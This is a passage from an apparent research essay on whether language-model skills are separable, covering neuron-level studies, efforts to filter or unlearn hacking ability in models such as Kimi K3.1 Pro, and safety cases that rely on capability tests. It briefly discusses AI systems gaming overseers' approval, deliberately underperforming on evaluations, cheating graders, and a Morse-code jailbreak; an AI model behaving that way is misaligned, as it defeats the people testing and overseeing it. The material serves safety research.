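| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
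| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

In all four domains, removing a domain's own neurons hurt performance on its tasks more, on average, than removing other domains' neurons. A double dissociation requires this pattern, but the result for social reasoning is much less certain. When Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels at random, a gap as large as the one between 7.9 and 3.7 appeared about 15% of the time, and one as large as that between 7.9 and 2.0 appeared about 7% of the time.

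The overall average hides this weakness because nearly half the tasks involve formal reasoning. Those 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains, whereas nine tasks form only 72. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

Social reasoning may look weaker because it is several skills. The nine tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and moral judgements, and a model may use different neurons to recognise that Wei is ashamed and that Ali is Wei's boss. Social tasks had the lowest overlap with each other, at 8.6%. If social reasoning is several skills, that would help explain why training a model on one good theory-of-mind test barely improved its score on another. However, some social skills seem to be connected. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models integrate theory of mind with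 pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

### Whether the domains reflect reasoning or vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, such as numbers in arithmetic problems or names and words for feelings in social problems, so the overlaps could reflect subject matter rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues ran two checks for this.

To test whether the wording of the problems could explain the pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model with 124 million parameters. It got 77% of the language pairs right but fewer than 10% of the pairs in each of the other domains, mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. This suggests that wording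 isn't enough to produce the full pattern in every model. But because GPT-2 rarely distinguished between the two versions, its neuron scores on the reasoning tasks may have been mostly noise, and a larger model could still group problems by topic.

The second check deals with this better. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording, using four different measures. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, produced groups that agreed with the four domains at only 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after a correction for similar wording, but the remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Topic therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the overlap.

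These checks compared the questions but not the answers. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, and many of the social answers are words for feelings, so a neuron that helps the model write "seven" could appear on the lists for several arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic.

### How many neurons to count

The separation also depends on how many neurons are counted as important. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. That means two tasks in the same domain shared about 247 of every 1,000 neurons on a list, and two in different domains shared about 185. Random lists of the same size would share about 50.

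Ablation gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models. Replacing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and about 2 points in other domains. Replacing the top 5%, or about 88,000 neurons, lowered them by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 in others. Replacing any 88,000 neurons would probably do some of this damage, because each replaced neuron carries a little information from the wrong version of the problem. Even so, the neurons just below the top of the list are clearly less specialised than those at the top.

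Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons. That is a reasonable reading, but the results also fit the view that different skills share general parts of the network. A task could depend heavily on a small set of specialised neurons and less heavily on a much larger set that many tasks use.

### General parts that the method can miss

Attribution patching finds the parts of a network that account for the difference between a model's responses to two versions of a problem. It misses parts that do the same thing in both versions, even if the model could not solve either version without them.

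The method could miss the kind of neuron that people who believe in general ability expect to find. A neuron that helps the model keep its place in a calculation, or recognise that it has to answer a question, could have the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Like neuron C, it would then score zero however much the model needed it. The same neuron could also help with the problems about Ali and Wei and score zero there too.

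The main ablation can also miss language neurons that addition depends on, if their activations are the same for both sums. Replacing one activation with the other then changes nothing, so the model still answers correctly and the neurons look irrelevant to addition.

Han and colleagues partly dealt with this by also setting the chosen neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, which removes their contribution. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. For the formal reasoning neurons, the drops were 6.2 points on other formal reasoning tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. The chosen neurons are therefore specialised by this test as well. But they zeroed only neurons that attribution patching had already picked, so this test would also have missed a general neuron with an attribution score of zero.

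Zeroing the social neurons lowered scores by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points elsewhere. The difference was statistically significant, but the model kept almost all of its social ability. It may have had back-up neurons, or it may have relied mainly on neurons that weren't on the list.

The study also leaves out several parts of how current models work. It examines neurons but not attention units, and only at the last token before the answer. The six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, had to answer without written reasoning. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on code and mathematics, which could have made the separation stronger or weaker.

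The study's four domains did not include strategic reasoning. In the social tasks, the model has to infer what someone feels, believes or wants, but it never has to bargain, bluff or plan against an opponent. On a strategic task, a model might use the social neurons to predict what its opponent will do and the formal ones to compare moves. It might also use neurons on neither list. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of separate neurons for solving equations and recognising emotions than for hacking and manipulation.

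### Grammar and reasoning

Researchers can also find the circuit for one task, meaning the set of parts and connections that accounts for how a model does it, and test how well that circuit performs another task. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) used this test to compare formal tasks, which concern the form of language (such as getting grammar right), with functional ones (such as reasoning and recalling facts).

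Circuits for formal language tasks worked better on other formal language tasks than on functional ones. Hanna and colleagues concluded that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though a given task may not need them all. This supports the finding that language is the most separate of the four domains. It is weaker evidence about whether technical and social skills are separate, because the functional category combines several kinds of reasoning with memory for facts.

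### Looking for brain-like networks

Other researchers have borrowed the localizer, a test that neuroscientists use to find networks in the brain. It compares activity during a task that needs a particular ability with activity during a similar task that doesn't. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words. When they set these units to zero, the models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox", and one wrote "of An O of An O of". When they instead set the same number of randomly chosen units to zero, four of the five models whose endings they published still wrote the usual ending, and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb".

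This worked in all ten models tested, but the results for reasoning and theory of mind were mixed. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten stories about people who held false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Zeroing the chosen units caused the expected damage in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

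All of these models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models might still have specialised units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, and the results were no clearer. Zeroing the theory-of-mind units, which were chosen with stories about beliefs, did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than zeroing random units. On all three theory-of-mind tests, zeroing units chosen with arithmetic lowered scores more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units.

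Jamaa and colleagues found that zeroing the units that responded least to hard arithmetic hurt mathematics scores more than zeroing the units that responded most. That is hard to explain unless the localizer, the method used to select units by their responses, had failed to find the units that matter for mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the method. This weakens the argument, which a believer in general ability could make, that the units selected using hard arithmetic help with any difficult problem, including working out what someone else believes.

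The formula for attribution patching suggests why localizers might fail. A localizer measures only how differently a unit responds to two kinds of text, so it would select neuron B, which responds differently but hardly affects the answer. Attribution patching multiplies this difference by the gradient, so it ranks neuron A far above neuron B. Localizers may also work better for some abilities than others. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), the units chosen for demanding mathematics scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how selectively they respond to it over other questions, while those chosen for theory of mind scored only 0.15.

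The two methods also give different results on how separate language is. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language units couldn't understand its instructions, so it failed every task given in words. In Han and colleagues' experiments, disabling the language neurons hardly affected the other domains. This is probably because the two groups disabled different things, so how separate a skill looks depends partly on what the experimenter disables. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed parts of each layer's final output, which includes information added by all the earlier layers. Han and colleagues changed a much smaller share of the neurons inside the layers and left the rest of the information passed between layers alone.

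### Communities of components

Researchers can also divide a network into larger pieces and ask which skills each piece supports. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) did this for three models from the Llama 2 generation. They use "module" to mean a component of the architecture, specialised or not. They measured which components mattered for each of many question sets, listed the skills each set required, and used both to link skills with components. They then grouped components linked to similar skills into communities.

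Each community had its own mixture of skills, but the skills did not group into the familiar categories of memory, language, social cognition and executive function. Bhandari and colleagues also trained only the components linked to a particular set of skills. This changed the weights more than training a random selection of the same size, but didn't clearly improve accuracy. Training all the components worked best. The researchers compare the network's organisation to that of the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised areas depend heavily on one another.

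The disagreement with Han and colleagues may be largely due to the size of the components examined. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains side by side in the same layers, so a large component could contain specialised neurons for each of the four domains and still look general. Broca's area in the human brain had looked general for the same reason. The Llama 2 models were also weaker than the ones Han and colleagues studied, and may have had less specialised skill to find.

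The training result is harder to explain by scale, but it is about where a model can store new learning, which may not be limited to the neurons it already uses for a skill. A developer who wanted to strengthen one skill therefore couldn't assume that those neurons are the best ones to train.

### The synergistic core

Some researchers think they have found a part of the network that combines different kinds of information. They look for synergy, which is information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose two people each see how a different coin landed. Neither can tell alone whether the coins match, but together they can. If both had seen the same coin, their information would be redundant.

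The total information that two sources give about something is the sum of four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

In the example with two coins, the total is one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and all of it is synergistic.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this idea to attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer. They recorded the strength of each head's output as models wrote 100-token answers to six kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, grammar and comforting someone after a loss. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information about the pair's next outputs was synergistic and how much was redundant. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while heads in the early and late layers were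 mostly redundant. An untrained model lacked this pattern, which appeared gradually during training.

The synergistic heads also seem to matter more. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of them lowered scores on competition mathematics more than adding it to redundant or randomly chosen heads. In a small mathematics model, using reinforcement learning to train only the more synergistic half of the heads raised scores more than training only the other half. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

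Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged their measurements over all six kinds of prompt, so their results don't show whether the same heads are synergistic when a model does arithmetic and when it comforts someone. This leaves open whether the core that combines information is domain general, like Fodor's central systems. They measured lost accuracy only on a mathematics benchmark, so the damage to social skill is unknown. The comparison with random heads may also partly reflect the importance of the middle layers. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads in the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer.

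*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar core in other models, but used only mathematical and reasoning tasks. The synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together on easy science questions but formed two distinct groups on hard ones. Models may therefore use the core mainly for difficult problems, as people seem to use the multiple demand network.

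The evidence for a core is also limited because it comes from pairs of heads, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Calculating every kind of synergy among six or more sources is impractical, and a model has hundreds of heads or more. Information that depends on three or more heads at once could follow a different pattern.

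Riedl and Rosas also explain that synergy requires parts that differ, since identical parts can provide only redundant information. So a synergistic core is compatible with specialisation and may even depend on it. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. The model may have to deduce who was in the house, guess who had a motive and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. Separate neurons could handle each of these tasks, but the model still has to combine the results.

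Attention heads could do that combining. Both sets of findings would then be correct, because they describe different parts of the network. To test this, researchers could disable the synergistic heads and measure the damage to coding, social reasoning and bargaining separately. Similar losses in all three would be good evidence that the network has a domain-general part.

### Mixture-of-experts models

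In a mixture-of-experts model, the division into parts is visible in the design. A small router scores the experts in a layer for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If x is the information arriving at the layer, the output is

output = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. With two experts at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the first contributes most of the result.

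The router learns whatever division helps the model predict text, so one expert might handle punctuation or word endings, and a single sentence about chemistry could pass through dozens of experts. Developers also usually train the router to use the experts about equally, which makes it less likely to reserve one for a rare subject. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite and found the same synergistic middle layers as in models without experts, so dividing a model into experts doesn't necessarily isolate its skills.

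None of the six models that Han and colleagues studied has experts of this kind, so the specialisation they found must have come from training, without a router to promote it. Their results don't show whether the neurons for a domain in a mixture-of-experts model would be concentrated in a few experts or spread across all of them.

Developers can also deliberately build specialists into a model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided the layers of an existing language model into four experts, each modelled on a network in the human brain. One expert handles language, another logic and a third social reasoning. They trained the resulting model, MiCRo, in stages to make each expert specialise. Disabling an expert greatly lowered scores on tests that needed its speciality, and sending more tokens to the social expert than to the logic expert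 changed how the model answered. MiCRo matched or beat comparable ordinary models on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

MiCRo shows that a language model can have separate technical and social parts without losing performance, but not that ordinary models are built this way. It is more useful as a test of the localizers. On the project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), the researchers report that the language localizer mostly picked units in the language expert and the arithmetic localizer mostly picked units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localizer did not pick units in the social expert, even though the researchers had built that expert into the model. They suspect the localizer used too few stories. Failing to find theory-of-mind units in ordinary models is therefore weak evidence that those models have none.

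### Separate neurons and correlated scores

Models' scores in different domains can rise together even if different neurons matter most in each. One reason is that developers improve all the neurons at once by using more data and bigger networks, as in the earlier example where programming and bargaining shared only a budget. Another is that each skill may need general parts of the network as well as specialized ones.

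Suppose a model's score in a domain is 100 × G × S, where G is how reliable its general parts are and S is how reliable the parts specialized for that domain are. Three models have an S of 0.9 for both coding and social reasoning, but their values of G are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They score 54, 72 and 90 in both domains. Their coding and social reasoning scores are perfectly correlated, entirely because their general parts differ in reliability.

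An experimenter now disables some of the coding specialists in the best model, lowering their S from 0.9 to 0.6. The model's coding score falls from 90 to 60, and its social score stays at 90. Disabling social specialists instead lowers the social score and leaves the coding score unchanged. Attribution patching would make the two skills look completely separate if the general parts had the same activations in both versions of each problem.

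Training could reveal what ablation missed. If practice at coding raises the second model's G from 0.8 to 0.9, both scores rise from 72 to 81. If it only perfects the coding specialists, coding rises to 80 and social reasoning stays at 72. Reasoning models' small and inconsistent gains in theory of mind look more like the second case. But most theory-of-mind questions need one short answer, and a model may already have all the general ability they require. Deceiving someone over several weeks would also require the model to plan, remember what it had said and notice when the plan was failing, so better general parts could help much more.

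## Whether one skill can be removed while the rest remain

Han and colleagues showed that disabling a few thousand neurons can hurt a model's performance on one kind of task much more than on others. Releasing a model that can program but can't hack is harder, because the model has to stay bad at hacking even when users let it reason at length, give it extra information or train it further.

Trying to remove one skill from a model is a strong test of the three views. Suppose a model scores 80 on both coding and hacking, and its developer tries to remove the hacking. If hacking is a separate skill, the hacking score might drop to 10 while coding stays at 79. If one general ability underlies both, hacking might drop only to 75, because the ability that remains is enough to hack with. Lowering hacking to 10 would then probably ruin coding too. If the skills are separate but share some parts,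 hacking might drop to 45, because the model can still use the shared parts to hack.

Attempts to remove one skill can give misleading results. The skill may survive only because the developer missed some of the relevant training data. A model that can still hack may also score low because it refuses to.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, has published a rare comparison of a model trained with and without hacking data. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by giving its July model, Kimi K3, much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software during this training. It traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. For the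 public version, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had to write an exploit (an attack that uses a flaw) that let it run any code on the target. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

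The extra training therefore added 57.2 points with the security data and 47.7 points without it, so removing the data left about 83% of the gain. This percentage depends on the measure of success. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, which makes strong models look more alike. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, single-attempt success rates would be about 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one, and about 72% of the gain would remain.

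The test also seems to be short. A test with 21 tasks would give exactly these scores if K3 solved 7, the unfiltered version 19 and the released version 17. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese model, scored 85.7%, which would be 18 tasks. The test could also have a multiple of 21 tasks, such as 42 or 63. But if it has 21, removing the security data lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The released version's improvement of ten tasks over K3 is much harder to explain by chance.

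Moonshot hasn't published the test, but outside measurements also show a large improvement in hacking. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives results from Artificial Analysis, which compared K3 with the released version of K3.1 Pro:

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (hacking) | 58% | 95% |
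| Cyber Index (hacking) | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

Hacking improved along with other tasks in which the model has to try something, see why it failed and try again. Scores on difficult science questions hardly changed. If hacking shares something with other skills, it is probably the ability to carry out long tasks on a computer, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

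K3.1 Pro is better at coding than K3, despite the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports "consistent gains in every domain", including a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks. But these gains don't show how much filtering affected performance, because they compare K3.1 Pro with K3 rather than with an unfiltered K3.1 Pro. If the unfiltered version would have scored 63%, for example, filtering lowered the score by 1.8 points.

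Several things may explain why so much hacking skill survived. Ordinary coding practice may have improved abilities that hacking also uses. K3 had also finished pretraining before Moonshot filtered anything, and by then it had probably been trained on a lot of text about security. Later training may have made it better at using what it had already learned, as reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to do. The filter may also have missed relevant material. For example, an exercise in fixing a memory error may never mention security, even though an attacker could exploit the same error.

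Moonshot wasn't trying to remove its model's hacking skill completely. Maier says the company wanted to keep its open model behind the best proprietary ones, and thinks open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code for flaws. A developer willing to lose some coding ability might have removed more of the hacking skill.

### Hacking as a by-product of coding

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from coding and reasoning rather than security training, which also suggests that hacking is hard to separate from programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the same abilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands make it good at finding and fixing flaws. This makes sense because a programmer repairing a flaw often has to work out which input triggers it and what the program does next, and an attacker needs to know the same things.

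Hacking ability, however, improved remarkably fast. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does well at everything but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security flaws that developers have since repaired. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

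A tenfold jump in successful exploits can come from general improvement as well as from a new, specialised skill, because an exploit takes many steps. If it takes ten, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 12 times as often as one that gets each step right 70% of the time.

Anthropic's account is weaker evidence than Moonshot's comparison in one respect, because it doesn't compare Mythos Preview with a version trained without security text. Even a model that wasn't trained on security tasks may have seen thousands of articles about hacking in pretraining. Anthropic's account shows that a developer can unintentionally produce a model that is skilled at hacking, but not that a model could learn to hack without reading about it.

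While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking skill more than its other skills. Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable overall, so the difference doesn't show that the experiments worked. Opus 4.7 was still a capable attacker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested models on 12 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that manage cryptocurrency, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each exploited one contract that no other tested model could.

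### Kimi K3's weakness at exploits

Kimi K3 seems to point the other way, because it did well on general benchmarks but lagged far behind US models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives credit for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32% and never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. The best US models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models.

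The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason for K3's low hacking scores. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. If this is what happened, K3's training data was accidentally filtered, and the result suggests that a model can learn to program well without learning to write advanced exploits. The low scores are consistent with the accusation but don't prove it.

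K3's weakness may not have been specific to hacking, since its score of 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggests that it also struggled with other difficult computer tasks. It still had some skill at long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it better than GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, at keeping track of an attack and recovering from failed approaches. Some of that advantage may come from size, since Artificial Analysis (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for K3 and 753 billion for GLM-5.2.

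K3.1 Pro weakens the evidence from K3 that hacking is a separate skill. Moonshot made it by training K3 further without the security data, and the score on the in-house exploit test more than doubled. K3 could apparently gain most of the hacking skill it lacked from other training. But the in-house test seems easier than ExploitBench, because K3 ran its own code in a third of the in-house tasks and in none of ExploitBench's. The most advanced exploits may still require specialised training.

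### Facts that a model can't work out

In Moonshot's test, the model could get most of what it needed by reading the source code, running an attack and seeing what happened. But much of biology consists of facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the temperature at which a particular bacterium grows best. Someone had to measure that, and a model that has never read the answer can only guess. Removing text from the training data may therefore reduce skill in biology more than in hacking.

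In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering pretraining data can protect open models against tampering, which means changing a model's weights, for example by giving it further training. Filtering makes tampering harder because the attacker has to find the missing facts and teach them to the model, rather than just train away its refusal to help with something dangerous it already knows how to do.

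Filtering is difficult because the same fact can appear in many forms. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for using a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A filter that recognised only research papers would miss both. A stricter filter removes more harmless text. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them but also removes 2% of the harmless ones. It would miss 50 dangerous documents and remove 19,980 harmless ones, some of which might be about vaccines.

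If filtering leaves a model's general reasoning intact, the model may also be able to use dangerous facts it never learned when someone gives it a textbook or lets it search the internet. A test without these aids would then understate what it can do. This fits the view that skills share general parts, since the facts belong to one domain but the ability to read a protocol and find the mistake in it is useful in many.

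The timing of the filtering could matter as much as the subject in explaining why dangerous biology was removed and hacking wasn't. O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering before pretraining, while Moonshot filtered only later stages. To test whether timing matters, researchers could remove security text from the start, train the model on ordinary programming and see whether it learned to hack anyway.

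### Removing a skill after training

Filtering pretraining data means training the model again from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the weights of a finished model. The developer collects examples of the unwanted skill and of everything the model should keep, then trains the model further to get worse on the unwanted examples, with a penalty for getting worse on the others.

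A skill that seems to have been removed may only be suppressed. Training a model to unlearn a skill may disrupt the last step in producing an answer and leave most of the knowledge in the weights. One way to check is to teach the skill again and see how much training it takes. If a model that never had the skill needs 10,000 examples to reach a score of 60%, and the unlearned model needs only 200, most of the skill was probably still there. This matters especially for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the retraining.

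A developer can also prepare for removal during training by setting aside a group of parameters and arranging for examples of hacking to change only those. Afterwards, the developer can delete the group to produce a public version and keep the full model for trusted users. In effect, this builds a module into a network that might not have formed one on its own.

However, the deleted parameters contain only what the model learned from the examples that the developer labelled as hacking. If training on ordinary programming examples also makes the model better at hacking, that part of the skill will remain in the other parameters. Deleting the group would then have much the same effect as Moonshot's filter. The developer could label more of the programming examples as hacking, but deleting the group would then remove more of the model's ability to program.

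### Models without social skill

Some researchers have proposed leaving out social skills instead of hacking skills. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more work on AI systems that avoid modeling how people think and behave, and so would lack theory of mind.

One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that a system that understands its overseers can undermine their checks. Suppose an AI designs a solar panel and its developers decide whether the design looks good. If the AI has learned what they like, it may aim for their approval instead of a good panel, and their approval becomes weak evidence that the panel is good. An AI that knows nothing about people could still design a bad panel, but the flaws would be unlikely to fool its inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a system that understands people but has slightly wrong goals might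 do worse things to them than a system that has no concept of people.

Evan Hubinger described a similar idea, "STEM AI", in a 2020 overview of proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a powerful model only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It might design new materials or prove theorems without learning that it has overseers, in which case it could hardly plan to deceive them. Like Drexler's services, it could be very useful without being able to do everything.

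The proposal can work only if learning technical skills doesn't also teach a model social skills. Reasoning models have made only small and inconsistent gains on theory-of-mind tests, which is encouraging. But those models had already learned about people in pretraining, so their results can't show what a model would learn from technical material alone.

The main objection is that people write technical text, and much of it is about people. For example, a programmer may apologise in a comment for a rushed fix, and a mathematician may warn readers about a step that students often get wrong. A model will predict these sentences better if it can infer what the writer was thinking. Even a set of drug-design problems with no commentary suggests that people get ill and want to recover.

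Supporters can reply that the amount of information matters. A model trained on formal proofs, code without comments and the results of physics simulations may be able to infer that people exist. It would still have much less information about them than a model trained on millions of novels and family arguments, and it would be worse at persuading an engineer to reveal a password. Some technical skills can be learned without human text. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely by playing against itself.

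The reply is convincing about safety but less so about usefulness. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while current models get much of their breadth from pretraining on ordinary language. A model without that pretraining might be so much weaker that few developers would accept the restriction. They could use ordinary pretraining and remove social material later, but Moonshot's experience with security data suggests that much of the skill would remain.

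A model trained only on technical material could also cheat without understanding people. If a program grades its answers, the model can learn to print the expected answers instead of solving the problems. To do this, it needs to know how the program works, but not that people will rely on the result.

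## What a safety test in one domain can show about another

A developer that has tried to remove a skill from a model needs evidence that the skill is gone, usually a low score on a test. An inability argument uses low scores to conclude that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the model, lists plans that could lead to a catastrophe. It then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out the plans could also do, and shows that the model fails them even after training on examples of how to do them.

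For a single test, the argument has these steps:

1. The test covers the danger, so a model that fails it can't do the harm in the way the test represents.
2. The test drew out the model's best performance.
3. Nothing that the test left out would let the model do the same harm.
4. The model failed the test.
5. So the model can't do the harm.

Suppose the harm is stealing a hospital's patient records, and a model fails a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Premise 1 is false if the hospital's network is easier to break into than the challenges. Premise 2 is false if the model would have solved the challenges with better tools. Premise 3 is false if the model could persuade a receptionist to reveal a password.

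*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives two ways to deal with untested capabilities. Evaluators can test every relevant capability, although there is no agreed procedure for listing them all. Or they can show that poor performance on the existing tests strongly predicts poor performance on the missing ones. Whether they can show this depends on how far capabilities are domain general.

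### Which premise each view threatens

If skills are separate, a low hacking score is no evidence of how well a model can manipulate people, so the test doesn't support premise 3. Even premise 1 is doubtful, because finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it might be separate skills too.

If one general ability underlies most skills, a low hacking score is more reassuring about other domains, but a high score in any domain is a warning about all the others. Some low scores also become suspect. If a model can prove difficult theorems but fails at hacking, the testers may not have drawn out its best performance, or the model may lack a few facts that someone could supply.

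If separate skills share general parts, a low score may come from one weak subskill, which a tool or a little more training could fix. Clymer and colleagues' version of the argument also requires the model to remain incapable while people use and modify it, which is especially hard to guarantee if skills share parts in this way.

Getting a model to perform at its best is difficult on any of the three views. The main proposal is to train the model on examples of the task done well, but *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes how this can backfire. If a model solves physics problems best by running simulations, training it on examples that all use algebra could steer it away from that method and lower its score. A model might also underperform on purpose, or testers may not think of the right request. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*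 (2025) mentions a system that gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, a behavior nobody discovered until after the system's release.

### From a hacking score to a manipulation risk

Suppose evaluators have tested many models for both hacking and manipulation, and the scores on each test follow a bell curve. A model counts as dangerous at manipulation if it scores at least one standard deviation above average, as about 16% of models do. The evaluators then test a new model for hacking only.

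If the correlation between the two skills is r and the model's hacking score is x standard deviations above average, the best guess for its manipulation score is rx. The uncertainty around that guess has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The danger line is therefore

(1 − rx) / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations above the best guess. For a model with an average hacking score, x is 0. With a correlation of 0.73, the line is 1/0.68, or 1.46, standard deviations away, and the chance that the model is over it is about 7%. The table gives the chance for other scores and correlations.

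| Hacking score | Unrelated skills | Correlation of 0.73 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 16% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| Average | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 16% | 35% | 41% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 16% | 75% | 97% |

The 0.73 correlation is typical of pairs of existing benchmarks, few of which test social skill, so the correlation between hacking and manipulation could be much lower. Even a test included in a general index may be a poor guide to that index. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its capabilities index, but the lowest was 0.46. If hacking and manipulation had a correlation of 0.46, the chance for a model with an average hacking score would be 13%, close to the 16% evaluators would have assumed without the hacking test.

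If hacking ability and manipulation ability have a correlation of 0.73, an evaluator who certified models with average hacking scores as unable to manipulate people would be wrong about 7 in every 100 of them. The hacking test is still useful, because it more than halves the estimated risk of manipulation. But certifying a model implies that the evaluator has ruled out the danger, and a hacking test can, at most, rule out danger from hacking.

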